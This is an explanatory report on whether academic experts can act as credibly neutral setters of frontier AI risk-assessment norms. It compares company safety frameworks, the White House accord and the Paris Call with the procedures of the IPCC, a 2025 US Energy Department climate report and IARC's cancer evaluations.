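# Academic experts as neutral setters of frontier AI risk assessment norms

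## What does credible neutrality mean, and who sets frontier AI risk norms now?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build these models, and nobody has yet settled how to judge the danger of a new one. That requires shared rules, called risk assessment norms, on which harms to test for, how to test, what result counts as too dangerous, and who judges. Companies profit from releasing models and states compete over them, so governments increasingly ask university scientists to help with the norms because they consider academics independent of both. People disagree about whether academics are independent and how much it would help if they were.

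In that dispute, it is easy to confuse whether people believe an assessment, whether the body that wrote it has come under the influence of the interests it should be judging, and whether governments act on it. A ministry can act on a report that few citizens trust, and governments can ignore a widely trusted report from a strictly independent panel.

### One threshold and the choices behind it

OpenAI grades its own models under its Preparedness Framework. The grades for cyberattacks include High and, above that, Critical. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* that the company "cannot rule out" Critical capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model, and that it was pausing work and slowing the model down. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra was the first model to meet the Critical threshold, earlier ones having reached only High.

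According to *Path to Astra* (2026), a summary on the Korean PyTorch forum, finding one unknown flaw in a well-maintained web browser can take a skilled security researcher weeks, and turning it into a working attack takes about as long again. OpenAI says Astra does this work without a person directing each step. A Critical grade also requires the company to have safeguards during development, not only before release. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* that OpenAI released Astra within days of the announcement, about a month after the pause. So the threshold marks a model as too dangerous to release without stronger safeguards, but it does not rule out release.

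Grading a model's cyberattack risk involves several choices. Someone had to choose cyberattacks as a harm worth grading, when a labour economist might have started with lost jobs and a child psychologist with teenagers who confide in chatbots. Someone also had to design the test, and the score depends on whether the target is a browser or a hospital network, how many attempts the model gets, which tools it has and how hard the testers try to draw the ability out. The threshold was set at attacks that need no human direction, but it could have been set at help that makes a mediocre hacker twice as fast. OpenAI decided the Critical grade itself. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's safety documentation for the model, includes outside evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, and by Apollo Research, a safety organisation,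 but those entries concern the model's alignment (whether it pursues the aims its makers intend) and how well people can monitor it.

Only some of these choices are questions of fact, such as whether Astra can break into a browser. How much danger the public should accept in exchange for a better coding assistant is a question of value, and a professor of computer science has no special authority on it.

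### Credible neutrality

A process is credibly neutral if its design favours no party and outsiders can check this. The idea comes from writing about blockchains. In *Credible Neutrality As A Guiding Principle* (2020), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, notes that people resent a government that spends 5% of national income on industries of its choosing, yet many of them accept the same government enforcing property rights, which shifts far more wealth. He thinks the intuition behind this is sound, and that people will accept large consequences from a mechanism (a set of rules and incentives that turns many people's inputs into a decision) if its design "does not discriminate for or against any specific people".

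Neutrality becomes credible when a large and varied group can see it, and each member can see that the others see it too. Buterin says a relatively uneducated observer should be able to recognise the fairness even in the face of hostile propaganda. In his view, a government that grants a 20-year monopoly to any invention runs a credibly neutral scheme, whatever its other faults, but one that appoints a committee to hand out $1 billion for curing cancer does not. A panel of professors that sets AI thresholds looks much more like the cancer committee.

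Buterin offers four rules for building a credibly neutral mechanism:

- Write no particular person or outcome into it.
- Make the rules public, and let the public verify that the operators follow them.
- Keep it simple.
- Seldom change it.

The third rule exists because a mechanism with fifty interacting parameters probably has some setting that produces whatever result its designer wants, while one with two parameters leaves little room for hidden favours. Tests of frontier models are uncomfortably close to the first kind. The fourth rule exists because each revision gives the designer another chance to help friends, with current knowledge of who stands to gain. It is even harder to keep, since a norm for AI that never changes soon goes out of date, and whoever sets it will have to break the rule to some extent. Fixing in advance when and how a threshold may change would at least stop anyone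 from changing it just as a model crosses it.

Public verification also carries a risk, because a full account of how a model broke into a browser would show others how to do it. Buterin would let inputs and outputs stay private as long as outsiders can verify, using cryptographic methods, that the operators followed the rules. A cruder version for AI would be to publish the test protocol and the verdict but keep the attack secret.

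Buterin also warns against purism about neutrality, which "is never total". Rewards for maintaining a blockchain, for example, favour people with cheap electricity. A mechanism must also solve the problem it exists for, a requirement he calls efficacy, because a credibly neutral mechanism can still be terrible. Where no credibly neutral option exists yet, he would temporarily accept an imperfect one with spending limits, an expiry date or an easy exit. An academic panel whose mandate lapses unless governments renew it would fit that description fairly well.

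Credible neutrality differs from expertise, independence and having no values. Suppose a leading expert on cyberattacks, retired and with no shares or grants, sets the threshold alone. Her procedure isn't credibly neutral, because nobody else can see how she reached the number. A panel split evenly between company engineers and the companies' fiercest critics would have few independent members, but its process could still earn wide acceptance if it had public rules for choosing members and settling disagreements. A credibly neutral system can also favor some values over others. The patent system rewards invention over much else that people care about, but it applies that preference to everyone alike.

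According to the news site Crypto News Navigator, Buterin later wrote that neutrality suits protocols and, within limits, some institutions, but that individuals should state their principles openly. He dismissed the alternative as "pretend neutrality". If he is right, an academic body should be judged by its procedures rather than by whether its professors are neutral. Many of the best-known professors hold strong public views about AI, and a good procedure would have to work despite that.

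### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

Neutrality alone doesn't get advice used. Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, asked why decision-makers take up some scientific information and ignore the rest, and largely the same team published the argument a year later in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003). They concluded that information has to reach a minimum on three standards at once:

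- **Credibility:** the audience believes that the evidence is scientifically plausible and technically adequate.
- **Salience:** the information bears on a choice that the audience actually faces, and arrives in time for it.
- **Legitimacy:** the audience regards the process as unbiased, and as fair to the values and concerns of the people it affects.

In Buterin's phrase "credible neutrality", "credible" means visibly fair, which is closest to what Cash and colleagues call legitimacy. They use "credibility" to talk about evidence. A distinguished scientist has plenty of credibility in their sense, but the people who must live with the threshold she sets may not think she had any right to set it.

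All three standards depend on who is judging. A state government may find its own water plan relevant and fair while the farmers it affects find it neither. Most audiences can't check the evidence themselves. Cash and colleagues point out that they instead judge credibility by proxies: who took part, which organisations stood behind the work, and whether "interests" seemed to decide the result. Academic titles are one such proxy, which explains much of their appeal to governments.

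Work can fail because it misses one standard, even if it does well on the others. For salience, the team cites the Global Biodiversity Assessment, which the parties to the UN biodiversity convention largely ignored because it addressed questions that had little interest for them. For legitimacy, the team cites the early years of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, when participants from developing countries began to object that too few scientists from those countries were involved.

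Raising one standard can lower another. If officials help frame the questions, the answers will be more useful to them, but critics will suspect that politics shaped the science. Scientists who exclude officials protect their own credibility but may answer questions nobody asked. Widening the membership makes a process fairer but can shift its focus away from the decision at hand. The same tradeoff could easily arise in AI. Company engineers know which tests a frontier model will pass trivially and which are informative, so a panel that includes them should write better tests, but outsiders will trust it less.

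The trade-off isn't inevitable, though. In southwest Nebraska, farmers and state water managers asked what would happen to the aquifer if they capped pumping or switched from corn to wheat, and government and university scientists built the model under peer review. A local water manager and a county adviser, each answerable to several of the groups involved, acted as go-betweens. Cash and colleagues judged that the arrangement met all three standards. Several water districts in Texas had no such ties, and by the late 1990s they were ready to regulate pumping but lacked the models to persuade their constituents. It can also help to set the agenda before the analysis begins. The US national climate assessment first gathered regional groups to do this, then left most of the analysis to experts.

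The framework is useful, and the evidence for it is moderately strong. The team drew on a literature review, workshops and four comparative case studies, in water, climate forecasting, farming research and fisheries. Nobody measured how much each standard contributes, and the authors say they have "yet to identify a successful formula" for balancing them. The water case also differs from frontier AI in that no single company owned the aquifer the way a company owns a frontier model.

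### Who counts as an academic expert

Even a tenured professor on a university salary, who keeps her job whatever she concludes about a model, may have students who want to work at AI companies. Other academics have closer ties. For about twelve years, Yann LeCun held both a chair at New York University and a senior research post at Facebook, later Meta. Fei-Fei Li co-founded the AI company World Labs while a professor at Stanford. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, opened in 2016 with funding largely from Open Philanthropy, a foundation with views about AI risk. Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal, chairs the International AI Safety Report and also founded the safety organisation LawZero, which backed a declaration on AI policy in November 2026.

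The only workable definition of an academic expert is someone with a research post at a university, and all of these people meet it. That definition covers only where they work, and professors differ greatly in who else pays them, what they own and whose permission they need to study a model.

A conflict of interest is a circumstance that creates a risk that a secondary interest, such as income, will sway a professional judgement. A professor with shares in an AI company has one from the day she joins a panel, even if she goes on to vote for the strictest threshold proposed, so the conflict is not evidence that her judgement was bad. A panel is captured when it has come to serve an interest it was supposed to judge, and both companies and states can capture one. This can happen through money, through the panel's membership, or through access, as when testers soften a report because they want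 to see the next model early. Shared outlook is the hardest route to spot. A panel whose members all trained in the same few laboratories might lean towards the companies, or towards the companies' most alarmed critics, and disclosure forms would not reveal it because they list only shares and salaries.

### Who sets the norms in December 2026

No single body sets frontier AI risk norms. Several overlapping arrangements divide the work, and academics have a different part in each.

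| Arrangement | Who picks harms and thresholds | Who judges | Part for academics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety frameworks | The company | The company, sometimes with outside testers | Advice and some testing |
| Government testing institutes, such as the UK's | The institute picks its own tests | The institute reports; the company usually decides on release | Some staff and partners |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Independent experts led the drafting; companies fill in much of the detail | Companies, under the European Commission's supervision | Many of the drafting chairs |
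| International AI Safety Report and UN AI Panel | Neither sets thresholds | Neither judges single models | Many of the authors and members |
| White House accord | The companies | Company teams, a hired auditor and a board committee | None specified |
| Paris Call | A common framework, still to come | "Qualified independent evaluators", where appropriate | Researchers are to help build the framework |

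Academics are most prominent in describing evidence and least prominent in deciding whether to approve a particular model. The EU code is the main exception. Companies still do most of the risk rating. *Path to Astra* lists OpenAI's framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Meta's Frontier AI Framework as documents in which a developer rates the dangers of its own products.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI) leaves that arrangement in place and adds checks around it. President Trump and executives of six companies signed the two-page text on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that each company should have internal controls on what its models can do, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator,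 and an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes problems. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord creates no legal duty, but Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves.

The September text had no dates. The administration's AI task force adopted its charter in October, according to Gold (2026) in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, and agreed on some dates with the companies on 3 December. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX are to form their internal teams and "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. Minimum internal standards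 for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have a board committee review compliance by the same day. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, noted that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

Oddly, a company has to hire its auditor a month before it has to have the standards that the auditor would presumably check. The larger weakness is that the company chooses the controls, sets the minimum, and picks and pays the auditor. An honest auditor could find every control working as intended even if that minimum is far too lax. The dated commitments also don't include publishing the auditor's findings, so outsiders would have to take the result on trust, and the accord does poorly on Buterin's second rule.

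The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which came out of a meeting President Macron of France hosted on 9 November 2026, has wider ambitions and even less detail. In the text his office posted, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards. According to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), they also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format. Developers undertake to support testing by "qualified independent evaluators", but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The text does not define "qualified" or "independent". It names researchers, policymakers and developers as builders of the framework, but gives specific duties only to policymakers and developers.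 Academics might well serve as evaluators, but no one has said how they would qualify.

The Paris Call sets no common risk limits either, and Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reported the French safety group CeSIA's complaint that it lacks teeth. The United States and China did not sign. Stanciuc counted six countries and ten companies as signatories, while the Dutch government's page lists nine of each, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaving out the Japanese company Sakana AI. Anadolu's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* reports that the declaration remains open to new signers, which would explain the extra countries but not the missing company. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed both the accord and the Paris Call, Google and Meta only the accord, and Microsoft only the Paris Call, so the promises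 that cover a model depend on which company built it.

### Four views of what academics can add

Supporters of a larger academic role argue that professors are the best neutral party available, since they neither sell models nor answer to a ministry, and they advance their careers by finding other people's mistakes. Sceptics reply that academics in this field depend on the industry for money, computing power and their students' jobs. Others object that academics lack the necessary knowledge, because the people who understand a frontier model best work at the company that trained it. Some argue, in the spirit of Buterin's essay, that neutrality comes from the procedure rather than the people. On that view, professors picked in private are no better than executives picked the same way, and either group might do under public rules.

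The two objections are hard to answer together. Public money could make academics less dependent on industry, but it wouldn't give them the knowledge they lack. For that they need access to the models, and the companies currently decide who gets it.

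## How does the climate panel combine academics and governments?

People who want a scientific panel on AI usually start from the IPCC, which has kept academics and governments working on the same texts since 1988. Its members are states, and "the Panel" means their delegates in plenary session. The scientists who write the reports keep their jobs, mostly at universities and research institutes, and the IPCC doesn't pay them. They judge what the published literature supports and do no new research for the IPCC. Three working groups cover the physical science, impacts and adaptation, and cutting emissions, and a Synthesis Report combines their findings. The sixth round of reports, finished in 2023, involved 782 authors, 66,000 papers and almost 200,000 review comments, according to *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency*.

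### From outline to final draft

Under the rules in IPCC (2013), a scoping meeting of experts drafts an outline, and the governments on the Panel then decide whether to have a report at all and what it will cover. A government can therefore keep a subject out before scientists start writing the report. De Pryck, who observed plenary sessions from 2014 to 2022, reports in *Governmental Approval* that some delegations have opposed the term "fossil fuel" in outlines. The main check on this power is that the outline contains only chapter titles and short bullet points, so the authors keep a good deal of freedom in how they treat each topic.

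Governments and observer organisations then nominate authors, but the Bureau chooses them. The Bureau is the group, mostly scientists, that governments elect to run each round. Splitting the two jobs makes it harder for a government to select only people whose views it likes, or for the Bureau to favour its friends. The Bureau may also appoint experts whom no government nominated. It must aim for a range of scientific views and regions and a mix of newcomers and veterans, and tell the Panel how far it succeeded. Governments still have some influence over the choice because they elect the Bureau, and according to *Politics of Approval*, attempts to shape a report begin with that election.

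The authors hold most of the power once writing starts, and their most likely bias is towards their own papers and school of thought. The rules require them to describe competing views that have significant scientific support, and to state their confidence in fixed terms ("likely", for example, means a probability of at least 66%). Outside experts review the first draft, normally for eight weeks. Governments and experts then review the second draft together for at least eight weeks. Each chapter has two to four review editors, who neither wrote nor reviewed the material, to help make sure the authors take the comments into account.

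When the report is finished, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies online. Outsiders can then look up what a government asked for and how the authors answered, so the process does well on Buterin's test of public verification. But the drafts are confidential until then, so outsiders can't check these exchanges while the report is being written.

### Line by line

At the end of the process, governments "accept" the chapters, which means they agree that the text is balanced without going through it in detail. But to "approve" the Summary for Policymakers, the short document that ministers and journalists read, they must reach general agreement on every sentence.

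Approval usually takes a week. The authors defend or amend each sentence from a podium, in front of the government delegates. When a dispute drags on, the chair sends it to a "contact group", with one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country, or to a huddle at the back of the room. A sentence passes when nobody asks to speak. If it never passes, governments can note the disagreement in a footnote or in the minutes, or agree to delete the sentence.

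After acceptance, the authors may still have to change the chapters to fit the summary. But they must list the changes in writing, and the summary must already agree with the facts in the chapters.

De Pryck notes that governments can't normally change a statement without the authors' consent, because doing so would expose the IPCC to severe criticism. Deleting a statement is easier, so although authors can block false statements, governments can in effect keep true ones out. According to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*, Finland wanted the 2023 summary to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change. Saudi Arabia objected, and the line was left out.

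But scientists can win when they refuse to back down. In 2014 governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice from the Synthesis Report. The philosopher John Broome, one of its authors, recalls that delegates became "suddenly more cooperative" when the authors threatened to resign. A year earlier China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil had opposed any reference to cumulative emissions, the basis of the "carbon budget" (the total carbon dioxide the world can emit before it passes a given temperature). The authors expected a fight because of review comments and rumours, and had prepared their chapter's text accordingly. According to *Changing climate change*, the budget was reportedly the last item in that year's summary to pass.

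In *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016) compared the drafts that governments received with the final text they approved for all eight summaries of the 2007 and 2013–14 reports. Every summary grew, by between 17% and 53%. Sensitive passages often grew too. A finding on the supposed pause in warming went from 54 words to 128, and one on global economic damage from 113 to 259.

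The exceptions concerned matters that negotiators were still arguing over in 2014, a year before the Paris Agreement. In that year's summary on cutting emissions, the section on international cooperation was cut from 677 words to 233, and three figures that grouped countries' emissions by region or income were removed. The Synthesis Report lost a box on the article of the UN climate treaty that defines the treaty's objective.

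For the 2014 summary on impacts, Mach and colleagues also classified each of 886 revisions by purpose. Authors made about two-thirds of the revisions before the plenary, after reading governments' written comments. These were mostly meant to improve clarity, scientific rigour and explanation. Changes made in the plenary more often concerned policy relevance, examples and emphasis. Readability rose in some summaries and fell in others.

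Chris Field, one of the four researchers, had co-chaired the working group that produced that summary. He called the approval process "a little jewel" in Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?*. He and his colleagues were in effect classifying changes to their own text, and a revision that one person considers a clarification might look to another like softening. A longer text also isn't necessarily stronger, since caveats add words. But the counts of deleted figures and paragraphs don't depend on anyone's judgement, and they fit what De Pryck observed. Governments leave things out of the summary, mainly where a sentence or chart would assign responsibility to particular countries, but they seldom make it false.

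### The glacier error and the reforms

The IPCC's scientists failed to stop its most famous mistake, a claim in its 2007 report that the Himalayas could lose their glaciers by 2035. The date was badly wrong. It came from a 2005 report by the conservation group WWF, which had relied on a 1999 magazine article quoting one glaciologist. Reviewers had queried the passage. Governments didn't go through it line by line because it was in a chapter on Asia and not in the summary.

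The error became a scandal in the winter of 2009–10, just after hackers published emails between climate scientists from the University of East Anglia. According to *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees*, the two episodes led to several changes in IPCC procedure. UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon and the IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, asked the InterAcademy Council, a body of leading national science academies, to review the whole process (Bommasani 2025, *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*). The review, published on 31 August 2010 (Hicks and Ward), found that the process had worked well overall but recommended stronger review editors, firmer handling of sources that had not been peer reviewed, and a rigorous policy on conflicts of interest.

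The Panel adopted such a policy in May 2011. That November, in Kampala, it made further decisions, listed in IPCC (2011), on how to run reviews and approval sessions. The rules now also include a protocol for investigating possible errors in published reports.

The IPCC's conflict-of-interest policy requires authors, review editors and Bureau members to disclose interests that could impair their objectivity or give someone an unfair advantage. Anyone whose conflict can't be resolved should not serve, with narrow exceptions. Holding a strong opinion doesn't count as a conflict unless the person stands to gain from it. The disclosures are confidential, so the public has to trust the IPCC to handle them well.

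A test came almost at once, in May 2011, when the IPCC released a special report on renewable energy and announced in a press release that renewables could supply close to 80% of the world's energy by 2050. The figure came from the most optimistic of four scenarios that the report examined in depth. Greenpeace had developed that scenario with a renewable industry association. Sven Teske of Greenpeace was the lead author of the study behind it and also a lead author of the IPCC chapter that assessed it. Steve McIntyre, a longstanding critic of the IPCC, drew attention to Teske's two roles, and some environmentalists agreed that they looked bad. Ottmar Edenhofer, a co-chair of the working group responsible, answered that authors with different backgrounds help keep the reports balanced.

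The government-approved summary was more cautious than the press release. It gave the range across 164 scenarios, and in more than half of them renewables supplied over 27% of energy by 2050. So the distortion came mainly from the press release, which had not been reviewed or approved.

Edenhofer's defence also applies to authors from industry. The 2018 special report on 1.5°C of warming had lead authors from ExxonMobil (Haroon Kheshgi) and Saudi Aramco (Mustafa Babiker), and campaigners objected to them much as McIntyre had objected to Teske. Engineers at oil companies know things about carbon storage and fuel markets that few professors do. With dozens of authors and thousands of comments, one employee of an oil company or a campaign group probably can't influence a chapter much. The worse problem in Teske's case was that he helped to assess his own work. Any academic with their own model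 can be in the same position, even with no outside employer to disclose.

### Who writes the reports

All member governments approve the summaries, but the authors come from a much smaller set of countries. The 2013 report on physical science had 209 lead authors and 50 review editors from 39 countries, at a time when the Panel had about 195 members. For the sixth round, the Bureau initially chose 721 authors and editors, 44% of them from developing countries and economies in transition, up from 37% in the round before.

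Authors' disciplines matter as well as their nationalities. For *Inside the IPCC*, O'Reilly, Vardy and colleagues attended twelve meetings of lead authors and conducted more than 200 interviews during the sixth assessment round. They describe the first working group as mostly physical scientists and the third, on cutting emissions, as primarily quantitative social scientists and engineers. They also found that people's experiences of the work vary greatly with gender, seniority and whether they come from a rich or a poor country, so a place on an author list doesn't guarantee much influence over the text.

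IPCC authors also assess one another's work. Researchers formally outside the IPCC now produce the emissions scenarios used throughout its reports, but Tol (2022), in *The IPCC and the challenge of ex post policy evaluation*, points out that they belong to the same group of experts as the people who assess the scenarios for the IPCC, and are sometimes the same people. He adds that few of them are economists, although economic growth drives the scenarios. Disclosure forms miss the outlook that such a group shares, which would exist even if no government or company took part.

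### Can a panel of governments judge governments?

Richard Tol, an economist at the University of Sussex who has written for the IPCC, thinks government control stops the panel from judging policies that have already been tried. Officials can accept a warning that their plans are too weak, because plans can change. They are much less willing to sign a statement that a past policy failed, wasted money or made things worse. This hardly mattered in 1990, when there was almost no climate policy to evaluate, but there are now more than thirty years of it.

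Tol offers four cases:

- The scenarios assume that incomes across the world converge and that there are no wars. In his view, governments of developing countries would not accept a forecast of stagnation, and the IPCC would not dare to predict war.
- Cost-benefit studies of climate policy, which earned William Nordhaus a Nobel Prize, have no natural home in the three working groups. In 1995 India and other poorer countries objected to a method that put a higher value on the lives of richer people, and the summary disowned the chapter that used it.
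- The 2014 draft summary stated that countries would struggle to agree on binding emission cuts, as economists had predicted since the early 1990s. Government delegates removed this. In December of the same year, negotiators in Lima gave up on binding targets.
- The 2022 report made little use of studies measuring what carbon taxes had actually achieved. Three of the five studies Tol compares put the effect at about a 0.12% cut in emissions for each dollar of tax per tonne, and 21 of the 24 models in the IPCC's database were more optimistic than that.

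The third case is the best evidence for his thesis, because governments cut a clear draft that proved right within months. The case concerns the section on international cooperation, which Mach and colleagues found had lost two-thirds of its words. The 1995 episode is more ambiguous, because how to value a life in India against one in Switzerland is a moral question, and delegates from poorer countries had good reason not to leave it to economists.

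The academics seem at least partly responsible in the first and last cases. Modellers built the scenarios, and authors decided which studies of carbon taxes to use in chapters that governments never edit line by line. Tol concedes that the chapters contain plenty of controversial material. They also do some of what he asks for. One chapter of the 2022 report concluded that most of the carbon-pricing policies researchers had studied reduced emissions. He would move control of the IPCC from foreign and environment ministries to research funders, higher-education departments or national academies. That might have saved the paragraph on binding targets, but it wouldn't make modellers any keener to publicise their own models' failures.

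Supporters of government approval reply to Tol that governments find it hard to disown a text they approved. Pachauri told a UN summit in 2009 that governments had approved the 2007 report "and therefore have full ownership of its contents". De Pryck considers approval a main reason for the IPCC's high standing with policymakers, and she notes that campaigners now use the summaries as evidence in court. Tol partly agrees, saying that political support was critical in the early years, that the IPCC has since won it, and that turning the IPCC into a purely academic body would put that support at risk.

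Approval binds governments only loosely. After the 2018 report on 1.5°C, the United States, which has since left the IPCC, had the minutes record that its approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings. At that year's climate conference, it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in opposing a motion to "welcome" the report. Even so, those governments were disputing what to do about the report, and none could claim it had been denied a chance to contest the science. That benefit seems worth losing some paragraphs from the summary, provided that the chapters stay free of government control.

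### Five scientists and one energy secretary

The American government tried a much simpler way of combining academics and government. In 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright picked five scientists, John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer, to assess the effect of greenhouse gases on the United States. All five had relevant credentials and a record of disputing mainstream climate science or policy. Shortly before, the White House had dismissed more than 400 scientists working on the official national assessment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration’s climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026). The five wrote their report in about two months, according to Carbon Brief, and the Energy Department published it on 29 July 2025. They concluded that warming might do less economic damage than commonly believed and that aggressive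 climate policies could do more harm than good.

More than 85 climate experts organised themselves to respond within the 30-day comment period. Their response, *Climate Experts’ Review of the DOE Climate Working Group Report*, edited by Dessler and Kopp (2025), ran to over 400 pages. To argue that climate models run too hot, for instance, the working group's five members had highlighted the US Corn Belt, which covers less than 1% of the planet and where changes in land use and natural variability have largely offset the warming. Nearly 11% of the DOE report's citations were to its own authors' work, against an average of 2.4% in the IPCC's latest volume on physical science. The difference is partly due to the number of authors, and is one reason to have hundreds, since five people writing on everything will cite themselves more than hundreds who each write on a specialty.

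In *DOE Climate Assessment Report*, Curry (2025) defended the exercise. She argued that earlier assessments had hidden real disagreement behind a show of consensus, and that complaints that the five were unrepresentative were political rather than scientific. She praised Dessler and Kopp for engaging with the substance, but said that nothing in their review would make her change a conclusion. She also quoted the policy scholar Roger Pielke Jr., who found the government's report fairly strong on emissions scenarios and extreme weather, and the rebuttal weak on both. So the five weren't wrong about everything, and an assessment that left out their better points would be worse. But a panel made up only of dissenters also excludes opposing views, which is the complaint made against mainstream panels.

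The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, a 1972 law that requires groups advising the US government to hold public meetings and keep open records. The court therefore didn't have to decide who was right about the climate. The department argued that the five had only exchanged facts with an official. Judge William Young rejected that argument in September 2025, as Bloomberg Law's *Climate Working Group Must Follow Advisory Law, Court Rules* (2025) reported. On 30 January 2026 he ruled that the department had broken the law. Records released on his orders showed at least 18 secret meetings. He did not stop the department from using the report or keeping it online.

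The Environmental Protection Agency had cited the report when it proposed to repeal its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger health, the legal basis of most federal climate rules. Discrediting the report did not prevent the repeal in February 2026, but it did change the agency's reasons. According to Inside Climate News' *Trump Administration Dropped Controversial Climate Report*, the agency said in a footnote to the final rule that it was not relying on the report "for any aspect of this final action", and it argued instead that the law gave it no authority over global climate change.

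The five authors were experts, and several had spent their careers at universities, but they weren't chosen through a process that the other side had reason to accept. A government that wanted a lenient or alarming verdict on frontier AI could just as easily find five professors to write it.

### What carries over to AI

Many of the IPCC's procedures would work for any subject. An AI panel could have one group nominate experts and another choose them, publish every comment with the authors' reply, appoint editors to check that authors address criticism, and follow a set procedure for handling errors. It could let interested parties comment on everything without letting them delete anything from the main report. Its press releases would need the same review as its reports.

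Other parts depend on conditions that frontier AI lacks. Climate scientists work largely from published papers and shared measurements, so 85 volunteers could check the Energy Department's report in a month, including recalculating its trends and tracing its citations. Nobody outside OpenAI could have checked the Critical grade it gave Astra in the same way, because the company held the model and most of the test results.

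Expertise on the climate also sits mainly in universities and public institutes. About 80% of the people who wrote the rebuttal worked at universities. The IPCC could drop every author from an oil company and still understand the atmosphere well. A panel on frontier models would find it harder to do without company staff. If it included them in proportion to their knowledge, the concern about Kheshgi and Babiker would apply to far more of its members.

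The IPCC is also slow. Its rounds now take six to seven years, and Tol notes that the gaps between reports have grown. When governments approved the outlines for the seventh round, they still couldn't agree on a timeline, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Delays and Disagreements*. The two reviews of a draft alone normally take sixteen weeks, while OpenAI went from pausing Astra to releasing it in about a month. An AI panel could cut each review to a few days, but it would then collect fewer objections and replies of the kind that let outsiders check the IPCC's work.

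## How does the cancer agency handle experts with conflicts of interest?

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the World Health Organization agency that classifies cancer hazards, works much faster than the IPCC and gives governments no say over the wording. Its scientists take about a year to judge whether something can cause cancer, and reach their verdict at a meeting of about eight days. A finding that a substance can cause cancer may cost its manufacturer a great deal of money, and the people who know the substance best have often worked for that manufacturer. IARC had to decide what to do with such experts, and a panel on frontier AI would face the same decision.

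### From nomination to vote

IARC calls anything it evaluates an "agent", including benzene, firefighting and night work. *IARC Monographs*, by Pearce, Blair and colleagues (2015), says that anyone can nominate an agent. Outside advisers rank the nominations, and IARC's staff make the final choice. The staff then search the literature for scientists to invite to a working group, and post the likely members' names and relevant interests online so that anyone can object. Members receive travel expenses but no fee. Early groups could have as few as ten members, but some now have thirty.

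*The Science and Practice of Carcinogen Identification and Evaluation* (Cogliano, Baan and colleagues, 2004) describes how members arrive at the meeting with first drafts and split into four subgroups, which cover exposure, cancer in humans, cancer in animals, and mechanisms (how the agent might cause cancer, and whether it would do so in people). The subgroups on cancer in humans and in animals each propose a grade for their evidence, such as "sufficient", "limited" or "inadequate". "Limited" evidence in humans means studies show a link that could well be causal, but chance, bias or some other cause remains a reasonable explanation.

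In the last days of the meeting, the whole group combines the grades. Under the older rules, the group reached a default verdict from the human and animal evidence, then could raise or lower it based on the mechanistic evidence. In January 2019, the agency adopted revised rules that treat mechanistic evidence as a third stream alongside the other two (IARC, 2019).

| Group | Label | Usual route into the group | Example |
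|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carcinogenic to humans | Sufficient evidence in humans, or sufficient evidence in animals plus strong mechanistic evidence in exposed people | Tobacco smoke |
| 2A | Probably carcinogenic | Two of these: limited evidence in humans, sufficient evidence in animals, strong mechanistic evidence | Glyphosate |
| 2B | Possibly carcinogenic | One of those three | Aspartame |
| 3 | Not classifiable | None of them | Coffee |

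The old rules also had a Group 4, "probably not carcinogenic". In nearly fifty years, the agency placed only one chemical in it, caprolactam, which is used to make nylon. The 2019 rules dropped the group.

The working group tries to reach consensus on the verdict. If that fails, the majority decides, and the published text explains the competing positions. Only the group's members vote, not IARC staff, visiting health agency officials or company observers.

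### Hazard and risk

A hazard can cause harm under some conditions, while risk is the probability and severity of harm at actual exposure. IARC's groups rank how strong the evidence is that an agent is a hazard, not how dangerous it is. In 2015 IARC put processed meat in Group 1, alongside tobacco smoke, because the evidence that each causes cancer is convincing. But eating 50 grams of processed meat a day raises the risk of bowel cancer by about 18%, whereas smokers get lung cancer at 15 to 30 times the rate of non-smokers. The WHO cites estimates of 34,000 cancer deaths a year from diets high in processed meat and about a million from tobacco.

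Cogliano and colleagues defend identifying hazards separately from estimating risk, because an accident or a new use can expose people to an agent that currently reaches almost nobody. But people tend to interpret "probably carcinogenic" as a statement about their own chances of getting cancer.

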